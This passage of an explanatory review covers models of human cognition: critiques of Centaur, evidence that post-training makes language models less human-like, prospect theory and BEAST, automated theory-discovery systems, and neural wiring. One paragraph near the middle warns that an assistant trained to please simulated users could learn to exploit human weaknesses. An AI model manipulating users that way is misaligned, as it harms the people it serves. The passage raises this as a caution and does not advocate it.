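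Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* describes two results from Bowers's team. In a memory test, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, the team could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond. Bowers told Science that these results mean Centaur can't be trusted outside its training data.

The digit result is the more serious of the two. Centaur has access to every word of a transcript, and nothing in its design makes it forget. It may learn to imitate forgetting in the memory experiments it was trained on, but in a new experiment it can still draw on the full transcript. The reaction time is harder to interpret. Centaur produces text, so the millisecond is presumably a number it wrote rather than a measured delay. Still, a developer would be unwise to rely on Centaur to estimate how long human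 overseers need to check an answer.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs the task instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and made three versions of the transcripts. The first had no instructions, the second replaced them with an instruction to always answer J, and the third kept only the participants' choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two versions, and on two tasks in the third.

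Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand the tasks. The false instructions to press J are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The people in the transcripts were trying to grow trees, so anyone predicting their next key press should ignore those instructions too. Deleting the instructions also leaves Centaur with a lot of information, since the rest of the text describes every tree and every reward.

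The results from the version with only the choices are harder to dismiss. On two tasks, Centaur predicted people better from this version, which leaves out the trees and points, than other models did with all of that information. A list of key presses does reveal habits, such as repeating a choice or alternating between two. But the rest of the text also helped, since on all four tasks Centaur predicted people significantly better from the original transcript than from any of the altered ones.

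The evidence is mixed on how well Centaur does when it has to act by itself. In the game where the odds switch without warning, Namazova and colleagues found that Llama adapted more reliably than Centaur, even though only Centaur had trained on similar games. They compared Centaur with simulated players in that game, so the result shows that Centaur responds poorly to rewards but doesn't measure how far its behaviour is from people's.

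Namazova and colleagues did use human data for the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines and have either one or six choices left. People with six choices left try the less familiar machine more often, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues, however, had reported that Centaur behaved much like people in simulations of the same task, earning about as many points (54.1 against 52.8 for people) and being about as willing to explore uncertain options. The two teams used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. Binz and colleagues looked at total points and one number summarising exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine as the game went on.

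Namazova and colleagues' last test was a card-sorting task that Centaur had not been trained on, in which people must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do, and an existing cognitive model predicted and simulated people better than Centaur did.

### Is there a mechanism inside?

Orr and colleagues would object to Centaur even if it passed all these tests, because it proposes no mechanism of cognition. They expect it could learn almost any data with statistical regularities, including patterns no human shows, such as memories that become easier to retrieve over time. A theory of memory rules such patterns out, so experiments can prove the theory wrong. If they are right, Centaur predicted artificial players poorly because of the data it learned from, and the same network might have predicted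 those players' moves well after training on them.

They also point out that Centaur has about 7,000 times as many parameters as there are choices in its training data. This ratio exaggerates the problem, because the training changed only the adapters. The adapters have about 105 million parameters (0.15% of 70 billion), or roughly ten for every choice, which still leaves a lot of room for fitting quirks in the data.

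Orr and colleagues also point out that nobody has given the text versions of the experiments to people, so nobody knows whether people would behave the same way in them. In a go/no-go task, for example, people press a key when they see one signal and hold back when they see another. Holding back is difficult because they have to stop a movement they have already begun to prepare, whereas Centaur only reads a description of the signal.

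In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a human mechanism Centaur has. They took four requirements from standard theories of the two-step task. The player must update the value of each option after every outcome, judge a rocket by combining its chance of reaching each planet with the value of the aliens there, remember the first choice until the outcome arrives, and have a memory that holds only a few items. Centaur met only the requirement to remember the first choice.

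Da Pelo and colleagues based these verdicts mainly on Centaur's design. For example, they concluded that it does not learn from outcomes because its parameters stay fixed during a game. But its predictions change as the transcript grows, and some of its internal activity might function as an updated value. Testing this would require looking for such values inside the network and altering them.

Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur with five ordinary language models on the two-step task, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lower scores are better, and a coin toss scores 0.69. The ordinary models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51, without any special training on human choices. However, they had been given a file listing which aliens would hand over treasure on each trial, which no player knows in advance. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the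 two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69. They also had to estimate the models' probabilities from repeated answers, whereas Binz and colleagues could read Centaur's directly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ordinary models can predict people as well as Centaur does.

A similar test with brain data shows that a high correlation can be misleading. Da Pelo and colleagues asked language models to write down the activity of 14 brain regions at each step of the game. Gemini's answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with real recordings, but the instructions included an example activity pattern. A model can get a very high correlation by repeating a typical pattern, without tracking what happens from moment to moment.

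### Why assistants make worse stand-ins

Many researchers who want to simulate people ask an ordinary AI assistant to play the part. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models predict human behaviour. It used Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that researchers built together after a public call for data. Psych-201 contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants and covers more ages and countries than Psych-101 did.

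Base models from three open families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, predicted people better than post-trained versions of the same models in almost every pair. The gap is given as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. The average gap was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

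These effects are small but have been growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models became more human-like over the same generations, so the widening gap comes from changes in post-training. The study did not include the leading commercial assistants, whose base models outsiders usually can't test.

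Assistants predicted people's actual responses less often than base models did, so overconfidence alone can't explain their worse scores. It may still contribute, because this score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that base models learned from human writing. This would fit the earlier finding that GPT-4o predicts that people will act more rationally than they do. A developer who tests a product on users simulated by an assistant may therefore miss mistakes real users would make.

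A popular remedy is to describe the person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and sometimes a diagnosis or questionnaire results. The interviews barely changed the models' predictions of individual participants, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. They didn't help even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. Such descriptions may still make a group of simulated people look more varied.

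Psych-201 also provided a new test of Centaur. A researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* had argued that such models should always be tested on tasks that need the same kind of knowledge as their training but were not part of it. On Psych-201 tasks outside its training set, Centaur was more human-like by an average d of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. This is good evidence that Centaur did not merely memorise its training experiments, although it comes from a team that includes Centaur's developers. It also shows that further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Centaur was trained to match what people did, whereas ordinary post-training rewards helpful or correct answers.

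The result does not address Bowers's objection about memory, because a model can improve on average across the Psych-201 experiments and still recall 256 digits. Those experiments are also text transcripts, and many involve the same kinds of games as Psych-101.

### Simulated users and test subjects

The safest use of a model like Centaur is to decide which experiments to run on people. Suppose a developer has 200 possible layouts for the page on which raters compare answers, and can afford to test five. The model could rank the layouts by how often it predicts raters will choose the accurate answer. If the ranking is poor, the developer wastes some money, but the final choice still depends on tests with real raters. Binz and colleagues proposed a similar use in psychology when they introduced Centaur, for instance to estimate how many participants a study needs. *Predicting Program Comprehension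 with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) applies such models to how people understand program code, which suggests another possible use. Developers who rely on people to review AI-written code could use them to predict where reviewers will get confused.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes 14 smaller models trained on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur, the smallest with only 135 million parameters. But smaller models may be less reliable. Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur, predicted people's behaviour well in experiments similar to those in its training data and less consistently in others.

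Simulating users is a riskier use of these models, because they have to act without a real person's choices to guide them. A developer might have thousands of simulated users talk to a new assistant before its release, to find answers that people misunderstand. Centaur's failures when it played alone are a reason for caution. Most of its training responses were also short, such as a key press, and predicting these well doesn't guarantee realistic conversation. A developer could check this by comparing some simulated conversations with real ones, especially the mistakes.

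A predictor could also serve as the choice model in reward inference. The network that imitated *Lunar Lander* players did this for one task, and a model like Centaur might do it for many. But even perfect predictions would not be enough to separate what people want from the errors they make, as in the example of the commuter's umbrella.

The raters who compare tone before they check facts show another limit. A network trained on their clicks would learn that they favour confident answers. Suppose the developer wants to know what would happen if raters had to check the facts first. The training data contain no such raters, and Liu and Ding's results give some reason to think the network would keep predicting the old pattern of clicks. The mechanistic model instead predicts that many choices would reverse.

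Developers should be most careful about training an assistant to please simulated users. The assistant can learn tricks that work only because the simulation is wrong, and real users will then get a worse product. It can also learn to exploit human weaknesses that the simulation reproduces correctly, which is the kind of manipulation that Kumar and Garrabrant warned about. Making the simulated users more realistic reduces the risk of learning useless tricks but increases the risk of manipulation.

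## How good are explicit theories of human choice and reasoning?

An explicit theory is a formula or program that a person can read, so a developer can check its assumptions and work out what it predicts for untested conditions. By contrast, a network trained on raters' clicks may predict them well without explaining them. Psychologists have tested explicit theories most thoroughly on gambles, because an experimenter can set the amounts and odds exactly and safely assume that people prefer more money to less.

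### Prospect theory

The obvious way to choose between two gambles is to multiply each amount by its probability, add up the results, and take the gamble with the higher average. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people regularly depart from this rule, and in 1979 they proposed prospect theory to explain how. It keeps the multiplication but bends both the amounts and the probabilities first. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave formulas for both bends. The value of a gain or loss x is

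v(x) = x^a for gains, and −L(−x)^a for losses

and the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

They estimated the constants from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and guaranteed amounts. The median a was 0.88, so a second $100 adds a little less value than the first. The median L was 2.25, so a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. The median c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With c at 0.61, a 5% chance of winning gets a weight of 13%, and a 95% chance gets only 79%.

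Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The gamble pays $6 on average, so the simple rule favours it. Under prospect theory, the certain $5 has a value of 5^0.88, or about 4.1. The $12 has a value of 8.9 and the 50% chance a weight of 0.42, which makes the gamble worth about 3.7. The theory therefore predicts that the person will take the $5. (If a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each one is w for the chance of winning at least that much, minus w for the chance of winning more.)

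The students followed a pattern these curves predict. They mostly valued a gamble above its average payout when the chance of winning was 10% or less, as lottery players do, and below its average payout when the chance was 50% or more. With losses they did the opposite, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts of the pattern.

Prospect theory's formulas describe how choices depend on amounts and odds, but people don't value $12 by raising it to the power of 0.88 in their heads. Many mental procedures could produce the same curves, so on its own the theory is at most a sketch of a mechanism.

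### Choosing by imagining outcomes

BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, does propose a procedure. Ido Erev and colleagues developed it from research on how people respond to experience. As Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, a person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average payout, and e is random error. ST comes from imagining how each gamble might turn out, with some imagined outcomes following the stated odds and others biased. Together, these outcomes account for four tendencies: expecting the worst, treating all outcomes as equally likely, caring more about whether an outcome is a gain or a loss than about its size, and avoiding options one would probably regret immediately.

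In a simplified version of the model, someone choosing between the certain $5 and the chance of $12 imagines two outcomes, averages them, and adds the gamble's $1 advantage in average payout. They first imagine the worst case, in which the gamble pays nothing and falls $5 short. Then they imagine a fair coin toss. If they imagine a win, the gamble is $7 ahead, the two outcomes average +1, and the total is +2, so they gamble. If they imagine a loss, the outcomes average −5 and the total is −4, so they take the certain $5. The same person can therefore choose differently on different days, even without the random error.

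Prospect theory and BEAST can also explain the same choice in different ways. When someone turns down a guaranteed $1 for a 1% chance of $50, they overweight the 1%, according to prospect theory. In BEAST, the person sometimes imagines the outcomes as if they were equally likely, so the $50 comes to mind far more often than it should. One way to tell such accounts apart is to let people choose repeatedly and see what each option paid. Someone who had read the odds and believed them would learn nothing from this feedback, and prospect theory's formulas don't include it, but it strongly affects what people choose.

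Two open competitions tested how well these theories predict choices the entrants had not seen. A slightly extended version of BEAST won the first, in 2015, without any machine learning. No version of prospect theory reached the top ten. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the second, held in 2018, which had 210 gamble problems for training and 60 for testing. Twenty models competed, and the only one that used no psychological theory came 16th. The winner was a machine-learning program whose inputs included BEAST's predictions and 13 features based on the tendencies BEAST assumes.

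A researcher would have to average the choices of about 24 other people to predict the next person's choice as well as the winner did, and about 15 to match the entry without theory. For the best entry without machine learning, which was also based on BEAST, the number was nearly 23, and the gap between it and the winner could easily have been chance.

BEAST had an advantage because the organisers had published it as a baseline and many of the problems gave people feedback. Plonsky and colleagues therefore also compared the theories only on problems with stated odds and no feedback, which prospect theory was designed for. BEAST's mean squared error was 0.0100, about half that of the best version of prospect theory (0.0198). Giving BEAST's prediction and a description of the problem to a standard machine-learning program reduced the error to 0.0092. BEAST's constants came from a wider range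 of data, which may have helped, but that probably doesn't explain why its error was about half as large.

Researchers can also train a neural network on a theory's predictions before training it on human choices. Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST to predict choices in tens of thousands of invented problems and trained networks to reproduce those predictions. They then trained the networks a little further on the few hundred problems for which they had human choices. These networks predicted the data from both competitions better than all earlier models. Ordinary machine-learning methods did badly on these data without this first stage of training, because a few hundred noisy examples are too few for them to learn from scratch how people choose.

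### What ten thousand gambles changed

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 gamble problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They used neural networks, rather than theorists' guesses, to find the best possible curves within the limits of each theory, and tested the results on about 1,000 problems kept out of training.

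| What the theory allows | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Bending the amounts only (expected utility) | 81.4% |
| Bending amounts and probabilities (prospect theory) | 82.3% |
| Any use of all the information about both gambles | 84.8% |
| A mixture of two value curves and two weighting curves | 84.2% |

The networks found curves much like those theorists had proposed, but with much less extra weight on small probabilities than in most applications of prospect theory. The ranking of theories depended on the amount of data. The 1992 version of prospect theory did better than the original on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. BEAST did well with little data but fell behind the unconstrained network as the data grew.

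Nobody can interpret the network in the third row of the table directly, so Peterson and colleagues tried theories slightly less restricted than prospect theory to find out what it had learned. The largest improvement came from letting the value of an amount depend on the amounts in the other gamble. If raters' valuation of an answer also depends on the answer it is compared with, that is a further problem for the usual choice model in reward inference, which gives each answer a fixed score whatever the alternative is.

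The mixture in the last row is the readable theory this search produced. It has two value curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight than equal gains. It also has two probability weighting curves, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. Two networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve to use. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the theory doesn't use the curves and instead predicts that people choose the worse gamble at a small, fixed rate. The theory predicts choices about as well as the unreadable network and needs less data.

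But the two networks that choose between the curves are not interpretable. The researchers could identify what the choice of value curve mostly depends on, such as the largest and smallest outcomes, but not what mental steps lead a person to it. They call the mixture a descriptive theory that someone would still have to turn into an account of the mental process.

### Finding a theory's mistakes with an opaque model

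A theory may mispredict a person's response because the theory is flawed or because the person slipped. A researcher who examines every wrong prediction will waste time on slips. Scientific regret minimisation, which Mayank Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses an opaque predictor to separate the two cases. If the predictor gets a response right and the theory gets it wrong, the response was probably predictable, which suggests a flaw in the theory.

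Centaur's developers tried this on an experiment in which people choose between two products rated by four experts. They first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, to explain the participants' choices. One suggestion was that people pick the product with more favourable ratings and, if the products tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. The formula scored 181.7, better than take-the-best, tallying or weighted addition, but far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

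They then looked at the responses that only Centaur had predicted well. In each one, the participant had picked the product with fewer favourable ratings, but a more reliable expert had favoured it. For example, if A is rated (1,0,0,1) and B is rated (0,1,1,1), the suggested rule favours B by three ratings to two. Some people choose A because the best expert, whose rating is listed first, favours it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best expert, which improved the score to 71.7.

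So a readable theory predicted these choices as well as a network with 70 billion parameters. But the researchers had revised the theory after seeing some of the responses it was meant to explain, so it needed a test on new people. Comparing it with Centaur also won't reveal any regularity that both miss.

### Letting AI run the experiments

In that example, a language model suggested a theory and people did the rest. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole cycle, including the experiments on people. Its system, AutoCog, also works on choices between two products. A researcher gives it the task, the range of experiments it may run and two starting theories. Each theory consists of a short verbal description and a program that makes choices.

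A language model first designs an experiment for which the two theories predict different results, and picks a statistic that should show which one is right. The system simulates both theories to check that the experiment can tell them apart. It then recruits participants online and records their choices. Next, it simulates the choices each theory predicts for the same products, compares them with the participants' choices, and asks a language model why the weaker theory failed. Another language model rewrites or replaces that theory, and the cycle repeats. Theories have to reproduce the data from every cycle so far.

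Jagadish and colleagues tested AutoCog on simulated participants whose strategy they knew. In one case, AutoCog started with take-the-best and tallying, while the participants used weighted addition. The participants' choices fell between the two theories' predictions. The language model inferred that both the number of favourable ratings and the experts' reliability must matter, and proposed weighted addition.

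Without noise, the better of AutoCog's two final theories was statistically indistinguishable from the true strategy. Recovery got worse as the researchers replaced more of the simulated answers with coin tosses. A language model rated how closely each recovered theory's mechanism matched the true one, from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.70 without noise, 0.60 with half the answers replaced, and 0.53 with three quarters replaced. With enough noise, AutoCog proposed that people choose at random.

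A language model is trained on text about the standard strategies, so it might propose them whatever the data show. The researchers therefore also simulated participants with strange strategies, such as alternating between the two options or following the least reliable expert. In most runs, AutoCog recovered four of six such strategies within five cycles. It needed up to 20 cycles to find theories that behaved like the other two, relying on a single expert and going against the majority of experts. AutoCog can thus overcome the language model's bias toward standard strategies, but it may need much more data to do so.

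AutoCog ran ten experiments on 250 real people over five cycles. The researchers measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people who chose product B, averaged over all pairs of products. The best theory's error fell from 0.093 to 0.0097, so its predictions went from being typically off by about 30 percentage points to about 10. The winning theory weights each expert by that expert's reliability raised to a power. The power differs from person to person, and changing it reproduces all three standard strategies.

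| Power | Weights for experts who are right 90, 80, 70 and 60% of the time | A = (1,0,0,1) or B = (0,1,1,1)? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 (tallying) | B, by 3 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 (weighted addition) | B, by 2.1 to 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.59, 0.33, 0.17, 0.08 (same choices as take-the-best) | A, by 0.67 to 0.57 |

The theory also predicted choices in an older study that AutoCog had not used, though less impressively. Its error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for ordinary weighted addition, which means it typically missed by about 19 percentage points instead of 23.

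Jagadish and colleagues consider this theory analogous to the one that Centaur's developers reached, which is encouraging because the two teams used different methods. But the theories describe different mental processes. In one, the person combines two simple rules, while in the other, the person adds up all the ratings, giving more weight to the better experts. Choices alone may not be enough to tell which is right, and AutoCog collects only choices and may vary only the ratings and the experts' reliability.

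In a second run, experts could give graded ratings, such as 4 out of 5. Two theories had the same error, 0.018. In the first, each extra point adds less than the one before, while in the second, people only check whether a rating passes some threshold. The researchers chose the first because the second predicted a nearly even split for more than half of the pairs. They then publicly registered its predictions and tested them on new participants.

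One test used pairs of products such as A = (1,4,2,2) and B = (0,5,2,2), where each number is an expert's rating. The first expert rates A one point higher, and the second rates B one point higher. If points count for less as ratings rise, the step from 0 to 1 should matter more than the step from 4 to 5, which favors A. People chose products like A 58% of the time, when 50% would mean no effect. On pairs designed so that the theories predicted different choices, participants also made the choice predicted by the new theory more often than the one predicted by each of the three standard strategies. A third test compared the same pattern of ratings at low and high levels. The effect was only 2.9 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval included zero.

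This is good evidence that people are less sensitive to differences between high ratings, much as they are to differences between large amounts in prospect theory. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because the registered comparisons left out the threshold theory that had tied with the winner, and a group of people with various low thresholds could also favour the option with the advantage in the low range.

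*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to more varied tasks, using a system called Auto-Psych. In the first task, people see two sequences of coin flips and say which looks more random. Most would pick HTTHHHTH over HTHTHTHT, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either. In the second, they guess which object a speaker means. In the third, they see a few numbers, such as 8, 16 and 32, and judge whether another number belongs with them. Auto-Psych ran new experiments for the first two tasks and used existing data for the third.

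Auto-Psych has two loops. The outer loop chooses the questions that should best distinguish the current theories and puts them to people online. In the inner loop, one AI agent looks for patterns in the data that the best theory fails to reproduce, and another proposes theories that might reproduce them. In all three tasks, Auto-Psych found theories that predicted people's answers better than leading theories from the literature, which the researchers had adapted to a common format.

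The winning theory of randomness judgments is more complex than the published theories it beat. It has 17 parameters for the group and six more for each participant, while the most complex of the published theories has seven for the group and none for individual participants. According to Prystawski and colleagues, much of this complexity is necessary to fit the data well. The theory has recognisable parts, such as each person's ideal rate of switching between heads and tails and a penalty for long streaks. But having so many parts makes it harder for a researcher to work out which one to change in a test.

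### When a better score means a worse theory

Other methods search for theories using only existing data. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) discusses several of them. CogFunSearch, which Pablo Castro and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with a program that predicts people's or animals' choices and has a language model write variations on it. It keeps the programs that assign the highest probability to the recorded behaviour and repeats the process. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) instead trained tiny recurrent neural networks, which carry a few numbers from one choice to the next as a kind of memory. If there are only one or two numbers, a researcher can plot how they change after a reward and read a strategy from the plot.

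A program is readable from the start, but this can make an invented mechanism look convincing. A tiny network doesn't depend on a language model's training on psychology, but someone still has to work out what its numbers represent. Neither method can reveal much about conditions missing from the data, whereas AutoCog and Auto-Psych can collect new data on those conditions.

Kwon and colleagues built a system called DisCo because a search for the best fit can favor programs that no person could have used to choose. DisCo also has a language model write and vary programs, but it checks each program for this problem before scoring it. For instance, a program may not use outcomes that haven't happened yet or the choice it is supposed to predict. A second component removes parameters that duplicate others or barely differ between people.

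The researchers tried leaving these components out on the two-step task, the game with rockets and aliens. They scored programs with the Bayesian information criterion, which, like Akaike's, penalises extra parameters. With both components, the average score was 221. When they removed both and started from one of the standard models, it improved to 158, though it varied a lot between runs. About 18% of the surviving programs gave different answers to identical inputs, and 2.5% used the choice they were meant to predict. Faulty programs therefore probably account for part of the improvement.

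The parameters of the checked models also correlated more consistently with participants' age and IQ. In every run with the check that Kwon and colleagues show, people who relied more on planning ahead tended to be younger and to score higher on an IQ test, as earlier studies had found. Some runs without the check had much better scores but different correlations. The correlations were small, around 0.2, but the programs had not been fitted to age or IQ, so they provide separate evidence about whether a parameter means what its name suggests.

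Passing the checks shows only that a mechanism is possible. In the standard theory of how people play a game where the best of three options keeps changing, they learn at different speeds from good and bad surprises. In DisCo's best program, they learn at the same speed from both, but gradually forget what they knew about the options they aren't choosing. This program fits better than the standard theory, which is some reason to take it seriously. A stronger reason would be a successful prediction that the standard theory doesn't make. If people forget, they should be slower to return to an option the longer they have left it alone, and an experimenter could vary that time directly.

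### Working backwards from wrong answers

A single choice between two options reveals little about a person's reasoning, because many different reasons could lead to the same choice. A wrong answer to an open-ended puzzle can reveal much more. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) has a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. A common mistake is to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

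LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for the rules behind thousands of such mistakes. For each puzzle, they started with a program that solves it correctly. They gave a language model the program and a person's wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They then ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched. Replacing "least common" with "rightmost" is enough to reproduce the mistake above.

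After the researchers excluded likely misclicks and answers that only copied a grid, the edited programs reproduced 49.1% of 7,402 wrong answers, with about three edits on average. Single-line changes reproduced only about a quarter of the mistakes, even though the researchers tried every possible one, more than 16 million in all.

The programs that produced the mistakes were also simpler than the correct ones. The method favours shorter programs, because it can replace lines but not add them, and it deletes any that no longer matter, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers for comparison. Those programs were 5% shorter than the originals, while the ones for wrong answers were 19% shorter. These figures are for the puzzles where people wrote the correct programs. The difference was larger where a language model wrote them. In about a fifth of the mistakes the researchers could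 model, the rule fitted only some of the examples. They suggest that people settle for a rule that is good enough, as Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing would predict.

The 49.1% measures fit, since the language model was given each wrong answer before it searched for a program. Several programs often give the same wrong answer. When the researchers planted 148 known errors, the method nearly always found some program that reproduced the answer, but it found the planted one only about two thirds of the time. The researchers could next give the same person a second grid on which the candidate programs give different answers. If one of them predicted the new mistake, that would be much better evidence that the person was using that rule.

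LeGris and colleagues caution that their method finds a rule someone may have applied but doesn't show how the person arrived at it, so even the right program would leave part of the mechanism unknown. The partial rules, for instance, fitted the first examples on the screen more often than the last ones. People may form an idea from the first examples and never revise it, or they may consider all the examples but stop checking too soon. The puzzles' designers may also have put the simpler examples first. Measuring how long people take and where they look could help distinguish these explanations.

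The right correction depends on which mistake people are making. If they fix on an idea too early, showing them the examples in a different order might help. If they stop checking too soon, it would make more sense to have them test their rule on every example before they answer. Similarly, a reviewer who accepts an AI's code after the first few tests pass could be making either mistake.

### Beyond amounts and odds

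Outside the laboratory, people seldom get exact odds. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) studied 1,000 choices between gambles that a language model had described in words. In one choice, the first option "cannot offer any surprisingly high rewards", while the second suits people who enjoy the excitement of a larger possible gain. The second option was always better, since it paid at least 2 and the first paid 1, but someone who read only the descriptions could sensibly choose either.

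In these conditions, GPT-4o with further training on people's choices predicted best, with an error of 0.011. Adding training examples labelled by BEAST made its predictions slightly worse. Using a language model to extract BEAST's features from the descriptions did worst of the main approaches, with an error of 0.040. For gambles described in numbers, a combination of BEAST and machine learning still beat GPT-4o. These results show that a theory can predict well when an experimenter supplies the amounts and odds, but be of little use when people have to work them out for themselves. They don't show that people stop imagining outcomes when they read words, because the language model may have extracted the features badly.

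Prospect theory has a similar gap. Before its formulas apply, a person has to decide what the options are and what counts as a gain or a loss. Tversky and Kahneman call this step framing and acknowledge that they have no formal theory of it. Framing is easy in a gamble, but someone offered a job with lower pay and more free time may see a loss of income or a gain in freedom, and the formulas predict different choices depending on which they see.

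These theories also have difficulty explaining long-term plans. The two-step task requires planning only two choices ahead and gives a reward within seconds. Someone who trains for years to become a doctor has to form smaller goals along the way, stick to them when they are unpleasant and sometimes give them up. A theory that fits behavior on the task may correctly describe how people use what they already know about the consequences of their choices, but it doesn't explain how they work out those consequences or decide when to abandon a plan.

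All of these experiments have a standard for judging responses. In a gamble, more money is better, and in ARC, the designers know the correct rule. Researchers can therefore identify mistakes and look for a mechanism that produces them. They can't score responses to a moral conflict this way, such as a choice between keeping a promise and helping a stranger. A theory might still predict what the person will do, but separating what they want from their mistakes would require disputed assumptions.

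Values also change, but these theories mostly treat them as fixed. An exponent of 0.88 or a loss weight of 2.25 is a constant that researchers estimate from someone's choices. The constants can differ between people, and Peterson and colleagues let the curves vary with the gamble, but neither kind of variation explains why someone would start to care more about money after having a child, or less after a serious illness. To predict such changes, a theory would have to include whatever produces the preferences.

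## How far has neuroscience got from wiring to function?

A person's values change through processes in the brain. A procedural theory lists the steps a person takes to reach a choice. An account of the neural mechanism would also identify which cells carry out those steps and what can alter them.

This could settle questions that people's choices alone can't answer. For example, people who compare products using expert ratings might mix two simple rules, or they might add up weighted ratings. If the activity of some cells rose with each favourable rating, in proportion to the expert's reliability, that would be evidence for adding.

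A model of a neural mechanism can also account for influences that a procedural theory leaves out, such as hunger, drugs or a stroke. A hungry fly usually starts to feed when it tastes sugar, but a full one may not. The rule "if sugar, feed" needs an exception for full flies, while a circuit model that includes the hunger signal would predict the difference.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) sets the most demanding standard for such models. It calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An emulation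 is a mechanistic model whose parts are neurons. Nobody has built a faithful emulation of any animal.

### Why the worm is still unpredictable

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 300 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. The map includes about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a chemical onto another, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. Forty years later, nobody can reliably predict from this map what a worm will do.

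The same wiring diagram can produce different outputs, even in a circuit of three neurons. Suppose neuron A sends a signal of 10 to both B and C, and B multiplies what it receives by some strength before passing it to C. If the strength is +1, C receives 20 in total. If it is −1, because B's chemical suppresses C, the signals cancel and C receives nothing. If B is also slow to respond, C receives 10 at first and then nothing, so C responds only when A has just switched on. A hormone could change the strength from −1 to +1 when the animal is hungry.

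Researchers lack most of these quantities for the worm. They can estimate a connection's strength only roughly, from the number and size of its contacts. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers used light to switch on individual neurons and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes other than those expected from the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch.

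Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act for anything from seconds to hours. The worm makes more than 300 of them, and biologists have matched 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs. None of the simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides. The dynamics of individual cells are also mostly unknown, because measuring them precisely means cutting open an immobilised worm and recording from one or a few cells at a time.

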